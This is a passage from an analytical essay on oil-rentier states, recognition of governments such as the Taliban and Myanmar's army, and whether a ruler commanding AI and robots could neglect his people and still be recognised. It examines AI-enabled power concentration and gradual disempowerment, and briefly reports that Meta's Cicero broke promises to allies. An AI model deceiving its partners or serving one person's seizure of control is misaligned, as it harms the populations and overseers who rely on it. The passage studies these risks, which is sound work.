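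If oil income lets a ruler ignore his people, he should find it harder to ignore them as the income runs out, and there are signs of this in Equatorial Guinea. Oil and gas supplied about 87% of government revenue in 2023, and the IMF projected about 75% for 2026. The government has cancelled many customs exemptions and passed a new tax law. In 2025 it planned to cut fuel subsidies, which would have raised the price of a litre by 150 CFA francs, about 27 US cents. It offered taxi drivers compensation, but one of their two associations said it would raise fares anyway. Obiang had enough soldiers to arrest every taxi driver in Malabo, but he would still have needed people to drive the taxis. The government then postponed the increase and halved it.

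Social spending fell from 2.3% of GDP in 2023 to 1.9% in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025*. The government has also tried to revive oil production by offering companies tax breaks, according to Radio Macuto's *Obiang malvende el sector petrolero de Guinea Ecuatorial* (2026). It made school buses free, but it had agreed to do so under an IMF-monitored programme. A ruler losing oil income may therefore spend years trying to recover it before he invests in education.

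### Why such a state can last

The economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in 1970, using Iran as an example. A rentier state lives on income from a resource or another asset, usually paid by foreigners, and so has little need to tax its people. A government that doesn't tax people doesn't have to bargain with them over what they get in return, and it can use the income to buy support or pay police. According to the theory, its ruler can choose whether to provide public benefits, so neglect isn't inevitable. Kuwait, for example, has long given its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs.

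In 2005 the anthropologist James Ferguson explained why so little of the investment in African oil reaches the wider country. The money goes to small, secured enclaves with close links to foreign head offices and skips the land between them. Companies and private guards keep order inside the enclaves, while people outside may have no working state. Ferguson thought this arrangement saved companies the cost of dealing with the surrounding society.

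Appel agrees that companies try to separate themselves from the country but disputes that doing so is cheap or that they succeed. The companies built the compounds as a kind of insurance against illness, power cuts and unrest. One manager explained that an upset stomach on a rig could turn a $30 million problem into a $100 million one. Even with their own generators and food, the companies relied on public roads, the airport and friendly officials.

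The political scientist Ricardo Soares de Oliveira (2007) asked how governments around the Gulf of Guinea could fail their people so badly and still survive. He called such a state a "successful failed state". Oil companies need a government that can sign contracts, banks will lend against future oil, and importing countries want the supply to continue, so all three have a reason to support whoever controls the capital city, whether or not he provides clean water. Their support can keep a government in power long after it would have fallen in a country without oil.

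### Angola and Oman

Angola took this further than Equatorial Guinea. During the civil war of 1975 to 2002, its government lost much of the interior to the rebel movement UNITA but kept the capital and most of the oil fields. Foreign companies kept pumping oil and paying the government. In the 1980s Cuban troops guarded oil installations run by an American company, even though the United States was supporting the rebels. When UNITA closed some oil facilities in 1993, the government hired a South African military company, Executive Outcomes, to help fight it. Oil revenue paid for the army that eventually won the war. Oil output grew for several years after the war but later declined, and the government's need to borrow continues to crowd out social spending, according to the IMF's *Angola* (2026).

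Oman is a good contrast because its rulers also held absolute power. It began exporting oil in 1967 under Sultan Said bin Taimur, who spent little on his people. In 1970 the country had three schools, with about 900 pupils, all boys. That July his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help and began building schools, clinics and roads across the country. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in human development since 1970.

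A rebellion in Oman's southern province of Dhofar helps explain why Qaboos behaved so differently from his father, which oil income can't explain. The rebels had a base in neighbouring South Yemen and were offering people schools and a different kind of society. Qaboos fought them with British officers and Iranian troops, but he also offered an amnesty and sent teams to dig wells and open clinics in the villages. Obiang's most dangerous opponents were different. According to Human Rights Watch's *Well Oiled*, there were three alleged coup attempts in 2004 alone, including one that involved South African mercenaries who apparently wanted the oil wealth and would not have been stopped by better schools.

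Qaboos probably also wanted to modernise his country for its own sake, since he kept building after the war ended in the mid-1970s. But if the rebellion gave him his first reason to start, a machine army could have removed that reason, because with enough drones over Dhofar he might have defeated the rebels without digging any wells.

### If AI produced the income

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this history to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings them money and power. If AI did the work, most of that incentive would disappear, and whoever controlled the AI could treat the population much as the worst oil states treat theirs.

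A simple calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose a government spends $3,000 on a child's basic education, which adds $500 a year to her earnings for 40 years. At a tax rate of 25%, the government gets back $5,000. If AI can do most jobs and the same education adds only $100 a year, the government gets back $1,000. A ruler who cared only about revenue would then close a school that he would have built before AI.

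*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a greedy ruler. States have served their people partly because they depended on those people for taxes, soldiers and ordinary cooperation. As AI takes over people's work, a government that spends on computing instead of schools may become richer and stronger than its neighbours, which may then feel they have to do the same. People could lose much of their influence even in a democracy, without anyone having planned it.

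One reply is that a very rich government could easily afford to be generous. If AI helped a country of 10 million people to produce $10 trillion a year, the government could spend $10,000 on every person for 1% of that. AI would also make some services, such as lessons and medical advice, very cheap. This is a serious point, because even a selfish ruler might give away 1% to be popular. But Equatorial Guinea's government could afford to be generous too. In 2011 it could have quadrupled its spending on health and education and still used less than a fifth of its budget.

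Another reply is that oil states differ too widely to support a general rule. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, and some political scientists doubt that oil makes countries less democratic. These points weaken the prediction that every government with rich AI projects would neglect its people. They are less reassuring about a man who already rules alone, because nobody could force him to follow Oman's example rather than Equatorial Guinea's.

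AI income would also differ from oil income. An oil field belongs to whoever controls the territory, whereas a country that rents its AI from abroad would send much of the profit to the supplier. If many companies sold similar AI, competition might drive down the profit and leave a small country's ruler with little income. But AI doesn't run out as oil does. Obiang has had to start thinking about taxes and taxi fares because his wells are declining, and a ruler with a lasting income from AI might never face that pressure.

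### What the enclave still needs

| Need | Main source now | What AI and robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power and clean water | Plants inside the compound | Run them |
| Skilled maintenance | Foreign workers on rotation | Diagnose faults now, and do more repairs as robots improve |
| Spare parts | Foreign manufacturers | Predict failures and make simple parts |
| Food | Imports | Remove most of the need by replacing workers |
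| Buyers and banks | Foreign firms | Find them and negotiate, but not make them buy |
| Protection from disease | Health programmes outside the fence | Keep the site running in an epidemic |
| Protection from unrest | Distance, guards and the navy | Most of it |

Using robots based on site to replace the 230 people who keep a rig going would be a far smaller task than replacing a civil service. It would also remove some of the site's links with the country, including the need for visas for foreign workers. After a failed coup in 2004, the government became suspicious of foreign workers, and when one company closed its plant for two weeks of maintenance, none of the specialists it wanted could get a visa.

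An oil site would need spare parts, but it can store pumps and valves for years. A data centre that earned money from AI would need new chips every few years to compete, and only a few foreign companies can make the best ones. The ruler would also need customers who could pay him and who accepted his legal right to sell.

Disease has sometimes given the companies a reason to help people outside their compounds. From 2004, Marathon Oil, its partners and the government paid for insecticide, bed nets and malaria treatment across Bioko, the island where Marathon has its gas plant. The share of children with malaria fell from over 40% to about 10% by 2016. Marathon had several motives, one of which was to protect its own workers, who were more likely to catch malaria when many people around them were infected. If robots had run the plant, the company would not have had that reason to help.

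Valuable equipment is harder to protect from unrest when it is on land. Between 2006 and 2009, attacks by militants in the Niger Delta at times shut down about a quarter of Nigeria's oil production. Machines could guard a compact site very well but a long pipeline less well, so a ruler would have reason to put his equipment offshore or inside a small fenced area.

With all this in place, he could keep control of the country but would govern only the site, where he would have excellent administration and plenty of revenue. Elsewhere, he might rely on others for whatever governing he couldn't avoid, as Obiang does. Equatorial Guinea uses a currency that a regional central bank issues for six countries, so Obiang can't print money as Mobutu did. Prices therefore rose by only about 3% in 2025, even as the economy shrank. Families pay for their own clinics, and traders bring vegetables by boat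 from Cameroon.

Leaving people alone also gives someone else a chance to govern them. UNITA ran schools and hospitals in the parts of Angola it held, and doctors who had left Myanmar's state hospitals helped the army's opponents do the same. A ruler with enough drones could destroy any rival administration he found, but to find one he would have to keep watching a population he otherwise had no use for.

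## The Taliban government: control without recognition

Obiang can sell oil and borrow abroad because other governments accept that he speaks for Equatorial Guinea. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and retook it in August 2021, control their country at least as firmly as he controls his. The Week's *Afghanistan five years on* (2026) credits them with ending decades of civil war and with funding the state through taxes and customs duties after donors withdrew. But only Russia formally recognizes them as Afghanistan's government, and they can't use their soldiers to force other countries to do the same.

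### What the Taliban have and what they lack

| | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal recognition | Russia, since July 2025 |
| Countries that accept a Taliban ambassador | Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan |
| Countries whose ambassadors have presented credentials in Kabul since 2023 | China, Uzbekistan, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Belarus |
| Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations | A diplomat of the former government, without a vote |
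| Central bank reserves in the United States | About $7 billion frozen in 2021, none of it returned to Taliban control |
| Foreign aid | UN agencies and charities spend most of it |

The lists of ambassadors come from Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). A Taliban ambassador said in October that several countries might follow Russia, according to Ariana News' *Afghan ambassador says several countries may follow Russia in recognizing IEA* (2026), but none had by early November.

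Neighbouring countries still trade with the Taliban because they run Afghanistan's customs posts. After trade through Pakistan broke down, Central Asian routes came to carry 48% of Afghan imports and Iran 46%, while India now buys a third of Afghan exports, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Trade Shifts From Pakistan To Central Asia & Iran* (2026). Imports rose 16% to $9.9 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, according to World Bank figures reported by Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster.

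The Taliban also collect taxes well. Domestic revenue reached 19.8% of GDP in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan’s economy shows resilience but living standards are falling* (2026). The economy grew by 4.8%, but the population grew by about 11% as millions of Afghans returned from abroad, so output per person fell by 5.6%. The government raised about $3.1 billion in nine months and spent slightly more, nearly half of it on security, according to Central Chronicle's *Taliban administration spent $1.49 bn on security in 2025*.

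The Taliban have had far less success with money outside the country. When Kabul fell, the US government froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. In February 2022 President Joe Biden divided it in two. Half was to benefit the Afghan people and went to a Swiss foundation, which had returned none of it to the central bank by mid-2025. The other half stayed in New York while families of people killed on 11 September 2001 claimed it in court. Ahlman (2022) attacks Biden's decision as ruinous for the Afghan economy in *Biden’s Decision on Frozen Afghanistan Money Is Tantamount to Mass Murder*.

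The families had won judgments against the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda. In 2023 a federal judge refused to give the families the reserves, partly because that would have meant recognizing the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which only the president can do. Non-recognition has therefore kept the money from both the Taliban and their creditors. In October 2026 a group of US states asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Ariana News reports 30 states (*Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims*, 2026), while Rahmati reports 31 (*31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion*, 2026).

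Afghanistan also lost access to the international banking system in 2021, according to the World Bank. The US Treasury has since issued licences that allow most ordinary payments, but many foreign banks still avoid these payments for fear of penalties. By 2024 the UN had flown in nearly $3 billion in dollar banknotes to pay for its aid work. The World Bank sends its aid directly to UN agencies and charities, which use it for clinics, schools and water (World Bank, 2025). Foreign organisations therefore do some of the work of governing that the Taliban don't pay for.

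It is hard to tell how much of this damage comes from non-recognition. The World Bank, in a report quoted by Amu TV, says non-recognition has severely restricted aid, investment and finance. But the United States and the UN had imposed sanctions on the Taliban long before 2021, and those sanctions are separate from non-recognition. Nearly every country recognises Iran's government, yet most foreign banks avoid Iran too. Recognition would probably help the Taliban most if the sanctions ended at the same time.

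### Recognising a state and recognising a government

No country denies that Afghanistan is a state. The dispute is over who may act for it. A coup or revolution replaces a government, but the state keeps its borders, treaties and debts.

The usual definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention, which countries in the Americas signed in 1933. Under the convention, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. It also says that a state exists politically whether or not others recognise it. Most international lawyers agree, though a state that nobody recognises can do little with its legal status.

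The traditional test for a government is effective control, meaning that it runs most of the country and seems likely to last. The best-known case is the Tinoco arbitration of 1923. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fled in 1919. The government that followed cancelled his dealings with a Canadian bank and a British oil company, and Britain brought a claim for both firms. Costa Rica answered that Britain had never recognised Tinoco and so could not rely on what he had signed.

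The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, disagreed. He held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica, even though Britain had not recognised it, because Tinoco had run the country for more than two years with little resistance. Taft gave little weight to states' refusals to recognise the government when they were based on disapproval of how Tinoco had taken power.

Taft still held that Costa Rica did not have to repay the bank's $200,000, because the bank had paid it out as the regime was collapsing, knowing that Tinoco and his brother would use it abroad. Anyone lending to a ruler whose treasury and personal funds were the same would risk the same outcome with every loan.

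In deciding whether to recognise a government, many states have given more weight to whether it took power lawfully than to whether it controls the country. In 1907 the Ecuadorian diplomat Carlos Tobar proposed that American republics refuse to recognise governments that came to power by revolution, and US President Woodrow Wilson followed a similar policy towards Tinoco. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, other governments continued to recognise him during his three years in exile. Mexico objected in 1930 that such judgements interfered in other countries' affairs. Since 1980 Britain has avoided most of them by formally recognising only states and deciding case by case which authorities to deal with.

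Many Western governments want the Taliban to improve human rights before they will consider recognition, according to *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026). The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* finds that the Taliban gained ambassadors and trade agreements without significant concessions on women's rights or their ties to al-Qaeda. Western countries' share of the Taliban's diplomatic contacts fell from about a sixth to a twentieth, and Iran became their most frequent partner. Yet about 20 European governments have pressed the European Union to open talks with the Taliban about deporting Afghans, according to Just Security's *A System Working* (2026).

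### Two seats at the United Nations

Each year, a nine-member Credentials Committee advises the UN General Assembly on who may represent each country. Both bodies usually decide by consensus, according to The Express Tribune. If they can't agree, they postpone the decision and the existing envoy stays. Postponement has kept the Taliban out of the seat during both their current rule and their first, from 1996 to 2001, when the envoy of the government they had overthrown stayed on.

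The committee has postponed its decision on Afghanistan's seat every year since 2021. *A System Working* presents this as a success, but it was written by the former government's ambassador in Geneva, who has an interest in the matter. The seat is of little use to its present holder. Afghanistan lost its vote in 2024 because the mission was short of money, and in September 2026, for the sixth year in a row, its envoy did not address the Assembly, according to *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026). Dostyar's *How the United Nations Can Turn Afghanistan's Seat Into a Path Forward* recommends a joint nomination, but the Taliban have little reason to share a seat they expect to win eventually.

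Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, took his post before the 2021 coup and denounced it in the General Assembly. The army dismissed him the next day. In September 2026 it declared his status revoked, as AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026) reports. It wants to replace him with a former colonel, but on 2 December the committee postponed the matter again, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). He kept his place even though China and Russia, which both have good relations with the army, sit on the committee.

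| | Afghanistan | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Land the rulers control | Nearly all | About a third |
| Whom the UN envoy represents | A government that no longer exists | A rival government with its own forces and clinics |
| Rulers hold the UN seat | No | No |

Control of territory evidently doesn't settle who gets a country's UN seat. The General Assembly can act quickly when enough members agree, as it did in September 2011 when it gave Libya's seat to the rebels while Muammar Gaddafi was still in hiding. *The Legality of Denying a U.N. Member State's Delegation Credentials* discusses that case and the earlier exclusion of South Africa's delegation for not representing the country's people.

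A state keeps its legal duties while people argue over who represents it. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). The army's representatives had defended Myanmar in that court while Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun held Myanmar's seat in the UN General Assembly.

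### Whether one man and his machines would be a government

If someone used AI to take over an existing country, the state would almost certainly continue to exist. Somalia had no working national government for most of the 1990s but remained a state and a UN member. It is less clear whether the ruler and his machines would be the country's government. No court or treaty has decided whether a government needs human officials, so the arguments here are inferences from rules written for other purposes.

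The case that it would count starts from the effective control he would have. In 1975 the International Court of Justice said that no rule "requires the structure of a State to follow any particular pattern". A head of state can also sign treaties without showing anyone else's authorisation, so one person could bind the country. Other governments would also have a reason to accept this view. If his drones sank a foreign ship, they would want to hold the state responsible, which would be hard to do while insisting that his machines had nothing to do with the state.

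Much of diplomatic law assumes that there are people to deal with. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host country agrees to receive a particular person as ambassador, whom it may later expel but may not arrest. These rules make little sense for software. The International Criminal Court, likewise, can try only human beings, and in July 2025 it issued warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader and chief justice. If a ruler had software in place of ministers or generals, prosecutors would have one suspect and no insiders to testify against him. Foreign governments might reasonably call such an arrangement one man's property rather than a government.

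The first view seems stronger while the ruler is alive and can sign his name. If he died and left AI in charge, nobody could sign, and other states would have much better grounds for saying that the country had no government.

They could also refuse to recognise such a regime on principle. When the white minority in Rhodesia declared independence in 1965, it controlled the territory, but the UN Security Council told states not to recognise it and none did. Some lawyers concluded that a regime that denies most of its people a say can't create a state, however firmly it is in control. Similarly, governments might agree that a government is not lawful if the country's people have no part in running it. But they would find this awkward because many existing dictatorships give their people hardly any say.

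Recent statements about human control of AI would not rule out a country in which one man commanded every machine, because he is human. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China's account of the November talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included this. To rule out one-man control, governments would have to specify how many people must share control or whom those people must answer to.

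The ruler could avoid most of the legal trouble by hiring a few dozen people as ambassadors to the countries that mattered to him. This would barely change the size of his staff, but he could not fully control them once they were abroad. Kyaw Moe Tun, Myanmar's ambassador to the UN, was one of about a million officials, and nearly six years after he changed sides, the army still has not regained the country's UN seat.

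### What recognition is worth

*Quasi-States* (1990), by the political scientist Robert Jackson, describes the opposite problem to Afghanistan's. Many former colonies became independent before they had states that could govern. Other countries accepted their sovereignty and mostly left them alone, so even very weak ones survived. Jackson called this legal protection negative sovereignty and the ability to govern positive sovereignty. Mobutu's Zaire still had a UN seat and creditors long after it stopped repairing most of its roads. The Taliban have considerable positive sovereignty, at least by the standards of poor countries, but other states withhold many of the benefits that Mobutu enjoyed.

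| Benefit | What a recognised ruler can do | What can happen without recognition |
|---|---|---|
| State property abroad | Draw on reserves and use embassies | Courts or foreign governments give control to someone else |
| Loans | Borrow in the country's name | Lenders stay away or charge far more |
| Treaties and membership | Sign, vote and join organisations | A rival may do it instead |
| Immunity | Avoid trial in foreign national courts while in office | A foreign court may try him |
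| Natural resources | Give buyers secure ownership | Buyers risk lawsuits and demand a discount |

Unrecognised rulers have suffered these losses. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court accepted that the British government had recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president, although Nicolás Maduro ran the country. Maduro's central bank could not access nearly $2 billion of gold in the Bank of England. After American troops captured the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega, a US court refused him head-of-state immunity, partly because the United States had never recognised him as Panama's head of state.

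The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that international practice is usually too generous to people who seize power. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he described two privileges. Under the resource privilege, whoever controls a country can sell its oil or minerals, and buyers abroad become the legal owners. Pogge pointed out that people who buy goods stolen from a warehouse don't become their lawful owners, while those who buy oil from a general who has overthrown a government do. Under the borrowing privilege, a ruler can take out loans that the country must repay even after he has gone. Pogge argued that both privileges encourage coups and help dictators stay in power.

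The Taliban have some of the resource privilege but almost none of the borrowing privilege. They have signed mining and oil contracts with foreign companies, including a Chinese firm whose oil contract they cancelled in 2025. A buyer can carry coal across the border today without knowing whether a court will accept the Taliban's signature in ten years, but a bank needs to know because its repayment may depend on it.

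If an earthquake did $1 billion of damage, a government that could borrow the repair money at 5% over 20 years would pay about $80 million a year, roughly 2% of what the Taliban raise annually. Without a loan or a gift, the Taliban would have to pay the $1 billion at once, about a quarter of a year's revenue, or leave the damage unrepaired.

A ruler whose country earned its income from AI would have less use for either privilege. He wouldn't need to prove that he owned an oil field, and he could perhaps pay for repairs from savings. But customers abroad would still need a lawful way to pay him, and their governments could forbid the payments. A firm that bought computing from him might also worry that a recognised rival would sue for the money.

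### What AI could do for a foreign ministry

Much of diplomacy is reading and writing. A trade agreement can list duties on more than 10,000 products, and AI could work out overnight what each proposed change would cost. It could draft notes in any language, look up what a counterpart conceded to someone else in 2009, and prepare answers to every likely objection. A small country whose foreign ministry has 50 people would gain far more from this than a large one.

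AI can also negotiate. In 2022 Meta tested a system called Cicero in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private alliances that nobody enforces. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Current models are far more capable, so a ruler could plausibly have better negotiators than any foreign ministry has today. But other governments could use AI too, which might remove much of the ruler's advantage.

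He would have to rely on these negotiators. If he gave each of the other 192 UN members one hour a month, that would take 192 hours, more than a full-time job. His AI could settle the details and leave him only to sign, as officials do for presidents now.

An AI would find it harder to make foreigners believe the ruler. Meta trained Cicero to be largely honest, but researchers later found that it had broken promises to its allies. A foreign government would probably worry less about the AI's honesty than about the ruler's, since an obedient AI would drop any agreement he told it to drop. Investors would worry in the same way about his promises not to seize their property.

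Political scientists have given two reasons why having to answer to people at home can help a leader abroad. In 1988 Robert Putnam pointed out that a negotiator can gain from having a difficult parliament. Suppose two countries are dividing $100 million a year from a shared gas field, and one negotiator says that her parliament will reject anything below $40 million. If that is true, the other side has to offer at least $40 million or get no deal. A sole ruler can make the same demand, but the other side knows he is free to accept $10 million. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down lose support at home, and that this risk makes their threats more believable. A ruler whom nobody can remove has less to lose by backing down, so his threats are less believable.

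Despite these disadvantages, dictators do make agreements, and they keep them when breaking them would leave them worse off. A ruler who expected to deal with the same neighbours for 40 years would have reason to protect his reputation. He could also keep secrets better than a cabinet and decide faster. Trust matters less where others can check compliance. The United States could limit missiles by treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 partly because its satellites could count the launchers. AI would make satellite pictures easier to analyse, but some promises would still be hard to check. A promise to keep no more than 100 launchers is much easier to verify than a promise not to use AI against a neighbour's banks, because software is easy to copy and hide.

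### How much a ruler could do without

The People's Republic of China spent its first 22 years without China's UN seat, which the defeated government on Taiwan held until 1971. The United States did not recognise the People's Republic until 1979. By then China had tested nuclear weapons, and an American president had travelled to Beijing to improve relations. A country that powerful could wait until other governments decided they needed to deal with it. A ruler with the world's most advanced AI might gain recognition much sooner.

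Taiwan is small and only about a dozen countries recognise its government, yet it is rich and sells advanced chips to firms around the world. North Korea has a UN seat and diplomatic relations with most countries, but it is poor. So having something that foreigners badly want can help a country more than formal recognition. Taiwan's customers, though, can rely on its courts and on firms with long records of delivering what they promise, and a ruler who had just seized a country could offer neither.

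The ruler of a middling country who bought his AI abroad would be in a position more like the Taliban's. Neighbours would trade with him because he controlled the border, but foreign governments could cut off his chips and spare parts without sending soldiers. He could buy some from smugglers at a higher price. That might keep his police drones flying, but smuggling would be a poor way to supply a whole country's hospitals and offices.

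A ruler with his own mines, chip factories and robots could do without loans, aid and most embassies. His main concern would be that foreign governments might recognise someone else. This happened to Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, when he lost an election and refused to leave office. In January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took his oath in the Gambian embassy in Senegal. Barrow had no army, but neighbouring governments recognised him and sent troops at his request. Jammeh's army chief said his men would not fight, and Jammeh left the country within days. Obedient machines would have fought, so the neighbours might not have sent troops, but Barrow, as the president they recognised, could still have asked them for weapons.
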